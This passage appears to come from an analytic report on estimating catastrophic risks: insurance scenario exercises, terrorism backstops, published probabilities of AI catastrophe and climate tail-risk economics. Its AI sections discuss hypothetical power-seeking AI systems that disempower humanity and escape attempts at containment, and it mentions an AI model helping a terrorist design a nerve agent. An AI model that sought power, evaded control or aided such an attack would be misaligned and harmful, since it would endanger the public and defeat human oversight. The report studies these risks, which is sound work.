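2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its annual probability and the losses it would cause.
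3. The organisers add the result to estimates for disasters that have really happened, and publish both the story and the figures.
4. They repeat the process with a new story.

Each story moves an event from the class that "God alone knows" to the class of imagined events. Suppose the underwriters give an attack on the power grid a probability of one in 500 a year and a mean loss of $50 billion. Including the attack adds λE[Z] = $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who didn't use the procedure and had a 25% chance of considering the attack would underestimate the expected loss by $75 million a year on average.

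Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers apart from the underwriters because people who invent a frightening story may come to believe it. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can give it a probability close to zero. The procedure is meant to correct exaggerated fears as well as overlooked dangers, if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are just as anxious, one bad estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology.

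The stories may be useful even if the probability estimates are poor. In one, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. A reader can look for points where someone could have stopped the attack, such as when the terrorist asked the AI model for help or used a laboratory without permission. An AI company should watch for such requests whether the annual probability of an attack is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

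### The terrorism data call

The proposal copies an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers sharply raised their prices for terrorism cover or stopped offering it because they had no data to model the risk, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). In 2002 Congress created a temporary federal backstop, which it has since renewed four times. If a certified act of terrorism causes more than $200 million of insured losses, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury pays 80% of the rest, until combined payments by insurers and the government reach $100 billion for the year.

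Since 2017 the Treasury has asked insurers each year to estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal, explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to work out which of their policies covered property and workers in that area, and how the losses would be divided among themselves, their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.

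The Federal Insurance Office's 2024 *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* gives the results for Las Vegas and Atlanta. The 2026 report gives those for Newark and for an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia.

| Scenario | Year of data call | Insured loss | Treasury's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 2023 | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Atlanta | 2024 | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
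| Newark | 2025 | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Ashburn | 2026 | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The Atlanta exercise produced results that would have been hard to guess. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, would bear $5.8 billion of the loss, more than all the large ordinary insurers combined. The Treasury would pay the captives $4.4 billion because their deductibles are small. It would pay the large insurers nothing, because their losses would stay within their deductibles.

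But these figures are losses, not prices. The Treasury doesn't ask how likely the bomb is, so each answer gives one possible value of Z but no estimate of λ. The totals also leave out small insurers and liability claims, which made up about 12% of insured losses after September 11.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The Ashburn scenario already comes close, since $12.9 billion of its $14.6 billion is for cyber losses at firms that depend on the data centres. The next scenario could be the failure of a major AI model, and insurers would at least have to find out which of their customers rely on that model.

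### Information or false precision

The probabilities are much harder to defend. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". In their mathematics, the errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, so they make the result less precise but don't bias it. This is doubtful if the underwriters all use the same modelling software or share a blind spot.

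Doubt about the probability also raises the expected loss, as it did for the faulty update in the risk register. If the chance of the power grid attack is equally likely to be one in 5,000, one in 500 or one in 50, the expected loss is $370 million a year, compared with $100 million if the chance is known to be one in 500. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the mean loss is finite, so their procedure can't be used to test whether it is.

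A detailed scenario can also make underwriters overestimate the risk. The probability of a bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, and the story matters only because it represents many similar attacks. If there is a 1% chance each year of a dirty bomb in one of 200 equally likely places, each place has a chance of 0.005%. Underwriters who read a vivid story about Atlanta and answer "0.1%" have overestimated it twentyfold. If they price the other 199 places the same way, the total comes to 20% a year. To avoid this, the organisers would have to define classes of events that don't overlap and ask for the probability of each class.

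Nuclear power provides a rough test of how well imagined losses match real ones. In 1957 US government scientists estimated that a major reactor accident could cause between $500,000 and $7 billion of property damage, as the Federal Insurance Office recounts. Even after adjusting for inflation, the upper figure is less than half of the $166 billion that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated for Fukushima. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since Fukushima involved three reactors and the $166 billion covers more than property. But the scientists correctly warned Congress that a severe accident could cost thousands of times more than a minor one, and that private insurers would not cover it alone.

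Estimates of loss are useful when insurers can count the policies that an event would affect. For a bomb, they can count the policies within a given radius of the blast. For an AI failure, they must first find out who depends on which model, which would be useful to know however likely the failure is. Underwriters should give probabilities as ranges, as a good risk register does.

### Mutual funds and government backstops

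*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. It suggests that AI developers set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with a government backstop for losses the mutual can't cover. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could supply more capital.

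The nuclear industry already shares losses in this way. A pool of insurers covers the first $500 million of harm to the public at each site, and the owners of all 94 operating reactors then contribute up to $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. A mutual of five AI developers would spread the loss much less, since each would owe about $3 billion to provide the same total. A disaster that frightened customers away from AI could also leave all five short of money at once.

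The terrorism backstop would not cover an AI accident, because the Treasury pays only for certified acts of terrorism. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses, and that programme might cover some AI disasters.

A backstop lets insurers hold less capital and charge lower premiums, but it doesn't reduce the expected loss. In all four terrorism scenarios, the Treasury would later recover 140% of its payments through a surcharge on every business that buys commercial insurance. If an AI backstop worked the same way, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. Charging each developer in advance according to its risk would reward safer systems, but the government would need the estimates of probability and loss that private insurers lack.

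## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

The worst harm that people think AI could cause is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Neither has ever happened, so every published probability of either is a judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even with the most extreme answers excluded. Some people multiply the probabilities of several steps to get their figure, and others give a single overall estimate.

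### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Carlsmith worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith divides this route into steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

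| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
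| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that skip a step, such as someone building the AI out of curiosity without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10% but did not change the figures for the steps. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, this time without a deadline.

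Small changes in the probabilities have a large effect on the product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%, so an error of the same size raises the product by seven points or lowers it by three. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

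He warned of two biases in his own method. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but twelve give 28%. People may also estimate a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, attempts to control it would have gone badly wrong, and the next step should look more likely than it does today.

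As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also give about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he already had the first answer in mind. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. But both estimates use the same six steps, so they may share any mistakes in them.

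### Products of uncertain probabilities

A single number for each step doesn't show how unsure the analyst is. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the two probabilities are independent, their product has a 25% chance of being 0.81, a 50% chance of being 0.09 and a 25% chance of being 0.01. The mean is 0.25, the same as if each probability were known to be 0.5, but the median is 0.09.

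Now suppose that one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes both probabilities 0.9 or both 0.1, with equal chance. The product is then either 0.81 or 0.01, and its mean is 0.41, which is 0.16 higher than the 0.25 obtained by multiplying the average probabilities. This difference is the covariance, the same term that a risk register omits when it multiplies an average probability by an average impact. Adding more steps makes all these differences larger.

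| | Each step known to be 0.5 | Uncertain and independent | Uncertain and moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, mean | 25% | 25% | 41% |
| Two steps, median | 25% | 9% | anywhere from 1% to 81% |
| Six steps, mean | 1.6% | 1.6% | 27% |
| Six steps, median | 1.6% | 0.07% | anywhere from 0.0001% to 53% |

An expected loss depends on the mean risk. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, two independent steps give a mean risk of 25% and an expected loss of $2.5 trillion. Using the median risk of 9% would give only $0.9 trillion. The median is useful for describing the sort of world we probably live in, since there is a 75% chance in this case that the true risk is 9% or less.

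The low median also depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. Suppose two things must go right to *avoid* a catastrophe, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The median chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 9%, which makes the median risk 91%. The mean risk is 75%. Critics of Carlsmith's list argue that several of his steps should be set up this way, because in a world with many developers someone will probably build dangerous AI even if most have good reasons not to.

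### Pooling different forecasts

When an analyst combines several people's forecasts, the result can depend heavily on the method. Suppose three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The average is 17%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The three odds are about 0.001, 0.01 and 1, and the cube root of their product is 0.022, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

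Averaging experts' probabilities is correct if exactly one expert is right and the analyst has no idea which. If one surveyor gives a holiday flat a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it almost none, the average is about 25%, which is far too high for anyone to sleep there. The geometric mean of the odds would make the flat look safe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities, using an example in which two experts say 1% and 10%. The average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, so the choice of method matters much less when forecasts are close together.

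The geometric mean has done better than the average in two large comparisons on questions whose answers later became known. It also gives the same result whether the experts see new evidence before or after the analyst pools their forecasts. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each expert's odds and the pooled odds then rise tenfold, which gives a pooled probability of 18%. Averaging gives 34% if the experts update first and 67% if the analyst averages first. Defenders of averaging can reply that the evidence should also increase trust in the expert who said 50%. Weighting the experts accordingly gives 67% in either order.

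Very high answers can dominate the average, while very low ones can pull down the geometric mean. The expert who said 50% accounts for 98% of the average, much as one pessimist could dominate SaferAI's estimates of cyber damage. Few people can tell 0.1% from 0.0001% by intuition, but if the most optimistic expert gave the second figure instead of the first, the geometric mean would fall from 2% to 0.2% while the average stayed at 17%.

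Taking the arithmetic mean of experts' probability estimates seems the safer way to calculate an expected loss when the experts hold rival theories about AI. The geometric mean is suitable when they share a theory and differ mainly in how they interpret the evidence.

### Bates's simulation

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates posted in 2022 under the name Froolow, replaced Carlsmith's single-number estimates with the spread of answers from a survey. The 42 respondents came from three online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but dropped the 2070 deadline and excluded disasters that people cause on purpose.

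In each of 5,000 simulations, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper on why nobody has seen alien civilisations. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates reported a headline risk of 1.6%, whereas pooling the answers to each question and multiplying the pooled answers gives 18.7%.

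| Calculation from the survey answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pool each question by the geometric mean of the odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Average of the 5,000 simulations | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in the simulations | 1.6% |
| Average of each respondent's own product | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in respondents' own products | 2.3% |

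The essay attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to uncertainty, but independent uncertainty can't lower a mean. The simulations average 9.65%, which is the product of the average answers to each question, apart from the effect of small gaps in the data. The remaining fall to 1.6% comes from summarising the simulations with a geometric mean.

Readers of the essay objected that 1.6% cannot be the overall probability, because a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% adds at least 2.5% by itself. Bates replied that any single figure is misleading and that the distribution is the main result.

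Correlation between a respondent's answers is a more serious problem for the distribution itself. The simulation mixes one person's optimism about the third step with another's pessimism about the fifth, as if the answers were unrelated. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the average risk rose from about 10% to 17.3%. This suggests that people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, which favours treating respondents as holders of rival theories.

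A few very low answers also greatly lowered the geometric mean, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% after Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

The simulated risks measure disagreement among 42 people, so it also isn't clear that they describe possible worlds. If every respondent had been unsure whether the risk was 1% or 99% and had answered 50%, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty.

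Bates's practical advice holds up against most of these objections. He gives the example of a house that has a 1% annual risk of fire if a good electrician wired it and 50% if a bad one did. The average risk is enough to price the insurance, but the owner should find out who did the wiring, because only a bad electrician's work needs replacing. For AI, one of the most informative questions was whether humanity could contain a system that was trying to take over. The self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at three in four, while the other respondents gave roughly even odds.

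### Surveys of researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The most general question asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. An expected loss calculated from the mean would be more than three times as large as one calculated from the median.

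Respondents saw one of four versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, which asked about extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the narrower event got the higher probability. Different people answered the broader and narrower questions, and many chose round numbers, so a few answers could move the median from 5% to 10%. An analyst should not read much into a difference of that size.

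*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, warns that question wording can change results substantially and that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be over-represented. It also reports that the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at every task) moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

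Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That is a reason to study those harms too, but it doesn't bear on whether 5% is too high.

Estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on how the question is worded. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk work gave a mean of 34% and a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. People who fear such a catastrophe are more likely to attend these events or to make a career of preventing it.

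### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments can compare specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear weapons, disease and AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The experts' figure was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction.

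The same organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, now run a regular panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The newest results on catastrophe come from a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and are reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Here a catastrophe means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

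| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. An expert who gave the figures for 2100 and considered the two scenarios equally likely would have an overall estimate of 6%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

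These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% from the 2023 survey, because a permanent loss of human control and the death of a tenth of humanity are different outcomes, and either could happen without the other.

The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this event, although superforecasters in 2022 had been far less worried than experts about extinction. The two groups may largely agree that AI will do serious harm but disagree about how heavy the tail is.

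### Testing forecasts of an unprecedented event

Waiting will do little to show which forecasters are right, just as the Shuttle's 24 safe flights did little to show how risky it was. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, someone who initially thought them equally likely to be right should give the first a 52% chance of being right and the second 48%. NASA could learn from losing a Shuttle, but there may be no such chance after an AI catastrophe.

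*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such figures to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on releasing AI models openly. It argues that a democratic state limiting people's freedom owes them an explanation they can't reasonably reject, and that no published probability is justified well enough for this. The essay accepts forecasting as academic work and as an aid to private decisions.

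This is a good argument against treating 5% as a measurement. But unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. As Carlsmith says, people's actions often express bets about the future even if they never make a forecast. A safety budget that makes sense at both 1% and 10% avoids much of this difficulty.

The reasons behind a forecast may be more useful than the number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that policymakers gain most from learning which events would precede a catastrophe, and less from the exact distribution of forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI examined why they disagreed. If such a group can agree on an early sign of danger, its members can use it to revise their views before any catastrophe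 occurs.

The experts have already forecast some early signs. The median expert's answers imply about a 16% chance that AI will cause the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2031. The experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031. The median forecasts are $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust the panel somewhat more on catastrophe, although skill at predicting reported losses five years ahead may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

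## Climate damage and the case of infinite expected loss

Economists usually judge a climate policy by comparing its cost with the expected damage it would prevent. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that under common assumptions the expected loss is infinite, even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. He called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means a society should give up nearly everything it produces to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Weitzman wrote about global warming, but his list of other possible catastrophes included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems".

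### How the expected loss becomes infinite

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. C is future consumption, after subtracting all climate damage, as a multiple of today's. Each of the argument's four steps needs its own assumption.

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99%. The crucial assumption is that this value has no upper limit.
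2. The logarithm of C equals μ + sZ, where Z follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumes that damage can push consumption as close to zero as one likes. If people know s, the spread of outcomes, the expected value of an extra unit in the future is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.
3. Nobody knows s, so people must estimate it from n observations. Weitzman assumes that they start by giving each spread a weight proportional to 1/s^k, which becomes tiny but never reaches zero. After n observations, the weight on large spreads is roughly proportional to 1/s^(n+k). The distribution of ln C then looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails.
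4. The overall expected value is an average over all possible spreads. As s grows, e^(η²s²/2) rises faster than 1/s^(n+k) falls, so the average is infinite. This requires only that n is finite.

With η = 2 and μ = 0, the value in step 2 is 7 if s is 1, about 3,000 if s is 2 and 66 million if s is 3. A one-in-a-million chance that s is 3 would add 66 to the average. If η is above 1, the expected loss of utility, the economist's measure of well-being, is infinite too. Unlike the infinite means in models of bank losses, this result depends on how people value what they have left.

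With more data, the problem starts at larger values of s, but it doesn't go away. If n + k is 50, the product in step 4 starts to grow only when s exceeds about 3.5. At that spread, an outcome one standard deviation worse than expected destroys 97% of consumption.

Weitzman's evidence for a wide spread came from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On average they gave a 5% chance of more than 7°C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming could release from thawing soils, and assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". The UN's climate panel has since narrowed the range of climate sensitivity, judging 2°C to 5°C very likely in 2021.

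The middle of the distribution is little help in estimating the chance of such temperatures. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions that both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C was 1.4% with a Pareto tail and less than one in a million with a bell curve.

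### Nordhaus on the conditions

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate and the economy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gave a simpler version. Suppose the chance that consumption C falls below a small fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^α, so that 1/C has a Pareto tail with exponent α. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least α, so a heavy tail alone is not enough.

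Nordhaus estimated the exponent α from output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He found that α was about 4.2 for all these declines but only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for declines of more than 70%. The most extreme of those all came from Liberia.

He concluded that with an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, more than economists normally observe. But he put the tail exponent into a formula that needs the exponent of the density of C, which is one lower, so the correct threshold is 3. With an exponent of 2.4, an η of 2.4 would be enough, and economists commonly use values of η from 1.5 to 4. His data therefore don't rule out an infinite result. They also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still send aid.

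Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is stronger. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were one in 10^20, but no society behaves this way. Nordhaus also used ancient ice cores to argue that warming per doubling of carbon dioxide can't exceed about 12°C, which would cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. But as Weitzman had pointed out, a limit on temperature doesn't establish the limit on damage.

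### How the answer depends on the bound

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, made the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite by capping how much that unit can be worth. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth (1 + T)² until warming reaches a chosen level, after which its value stays constant. The table uses his formulas to compare an exponential distribution of warming with a Pareto-type distribution whose tail exponent is 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C.

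| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption lost at that point | Expected value, exponential tail | Expected value, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 50°C | 98% | 13.0 | 39 |
| No cap | | 13.0 | infinite |

With a cap at 5°C, the exponential distribution justifies more spending than the Pareto because it gives higher odds of moderate warming. Pindyck concluded that a heavy tail by itself offers little guidance for policy. But the table also supports Weitzman, because the Pareto column never levels off as the cap rises. The exponential column levels off at 13, so an analyst using that distribution can set the cap too high without doing harm.

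Weitzman had put a bound in his own model. Let V be the value that a society places on avoiding a catastrophe, in multiples of its consumption. If V is 100, the society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a one-in-10,000 risk. With η = 2, the share it would give up to remove a risk of probability q is

qV/(1 + qV)

| Value of avoiding catastrophe, V | Share given up to remove a 0.5% risk | Share given up to remove a 0.005% risk |
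|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 33% |

Only the product of q and V matters, so a tenfold error in V has the same effect as a tenfold error in the probability. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure from studies of the value of a statistical life, but thought the figure for a whole civilisation was presumably much higher.

The shares of national income worth spending to prevent different catastrophes can't simply be added up. Pindyck imagined 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Preventing all 12 would take 120% of income, so a society must spend less on each than it would if it faced that one alone.

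### What survives the criticism

Some economists objected that placing infinite value on the first unit of consumption transferred to the future doesn't justify infinite spending, just as a starving traveller may place unlimited value on the first bite but need only one meal. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) accepted this for people who can make such transfers with certainty. But cutting emissions only changes the odds of different outcomes. If damage grows with the square of warming, and the probability density of warming falls as 1/T² under every policy, the expected loss is infinite at every level of spending when relative risk aversion (η) is 1.5 or higher.

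Millner also noted that people could start with an exponential distribution for s, which would remove the Pareto-like tail. The answer in Weitzman's model would still be infinite, because e^(η²s²/2) grows faster than an exponential distribution declines. To make it finite, the weight on large values of s would have to fall about as fast as the tail of a bell curve.

A more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature, so warming by any given date may have a maximum even if the eventual warming doesn't. Millner replied that consumption could still fall to zero at some finite temperature. He noted that some consumption remains under standard damage formulas even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

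He found the objection to unbounded utility convincing, so he tried a utility function that stays finite at zero consumption, with a parameter ν that controls how bad zero consumption is. Raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowered the expected value of an extra unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further made relatively little difference. Choosing ν is partly a moral judgement about how bad it would be to lose everyone.

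Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he argued that removing the infinity leaves a finite answer that depends on how the analyst cut off the tail. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his climate model, so attacking that function also cast doubt on the model's results. The critics are right that the infinite figure can't guide a budget, but Weitzman is also right that the finite answer depends on the cut-off.

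Nordhaus describes a way to check for this problem. Suppose planners must decide how far buildings should stand from an earthquake fault. They calculate the distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 1,000 and 10,000 years. They can use the answer if it settles down, but if the distance keeps growing, it depends on the cutoff they chose. Rare outcomes can matter greatly even when the answer settles. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

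### Gains as uncertain as losses

Weitzman wrote that he concentrated on what might go wrong rather than what might go right. But the distribution in step 3 has two heavy tails, and in the upper tail people become enormously rich. Whether the possible gains offset the possible losses depends on η.

Suppose consumption is equally likely to rise tenfold or fall to a tenth. The middle column shows the certain level of consumption, as a multiple of today's, that would be just as good as this gamble. The last column applies the same values of η to Weitzman's two heavy tails.

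| Risk aversion η | Equally good certain consumption | Expected utility with two heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05 | infinitely high |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | infinitely high |
| 1 | 1.0 | finite |
| 2 | 0.2 | infinitely low |

With η = 2, people would give up 80% of their consumption to avoid the gamble, and with η = 0.5 they would turn down a guaranteed doubling of consumption to take it. The same uncertainty about s can therefore justify unlimited caution or unlimited risk-taking, depending on η. If utility is bounded above and below, the answer is finite but depends on both bounds. When a technology could bring vast gains as well as disaster, analysts should show the result for several values of η.

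### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Even if losses are bounded, experts may disagree about the probabilities. Suppose a government is choosing among three climate policies, and warming could be mild, moderate or severe. The first three columns of figures show the total cost of emissions cuts and climate damage, in trillions of dollars. The best guess is a 70% chance of mild warming, 25% of moderate and 5% of severe. A more pessimistic group of experts puts the chances at 40%, 30% and 30%.

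| Policy | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Expected cost, best guess | Expected cost, pessimists | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 72 |
| Gradual cuts | 14 | 18 | 44 | 16.5 | 24.2 | 16 |
| Deep cuts | 20 | 20 | 28 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 20 |

Waiting has the lowest expected cost, $10 trillion under the best-guess probabilities. The main objection is that this result depends on the 5% chance assigned to severe warming. If the chance of moderate warming stays at 25%, gradual cuts become cheaper than waiting once the chance of severe warming exceeds 14%, and deep cuts become the cheapest option above 23%.

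Maximin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, ranks policies by their worst expected result across all the sets of probabilities that the government considers plausible. Deep cuts rank first here, with a worst expected result of $22.4 trillion. The drawback is that the most pessimistic experts decide the outcome. If they had put the chances at 55%, 30% and 15%, gradual cuts would have ranked first. The rule also can't rank policies that all leave an infinite expected loss, so it doesn't remove the need for a bound.

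Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and the lowest cost available for the same outcome. If warming is severe, waiting costs $100 trillion and deep cuts cost $28 trillion, so the regret from waiting is $72 trillion. Gradual cuts minimize the largest possible regret, at $16 trillion.

Critics of minimax regret object that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose the government also considers a crash programme that costs $60 trillion if warming is mild or moderate and $20 trillion if it is severe. The largest regret from gradual cuts rises to $24 trillion, while that from deep cuts stays at $20 trillion. Under minimax regret, the government would now choose deep cuts, even though the crash programme's largest regret is $60 trillion.

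Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and redesign it. They look for results like the 14% and 23% thresholds above. A government might respond by starting with gradual emissions cuts and deepening them if warming looks severe.

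Such a plan works only if there is time to correct course. Weitzman roughly estimates that 70% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after 10 years, 35% after 100 and 20% after 1,000. The main objection to the method is that analysts must choose which futures to simulate and what counts as acceptable. If the limit is $30 trillion, only deep cuts are acceptable in all three outcomes, but at $50 trillion gradual cuts are too. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds also gives each future a weight, which amounts to an unstated probability.

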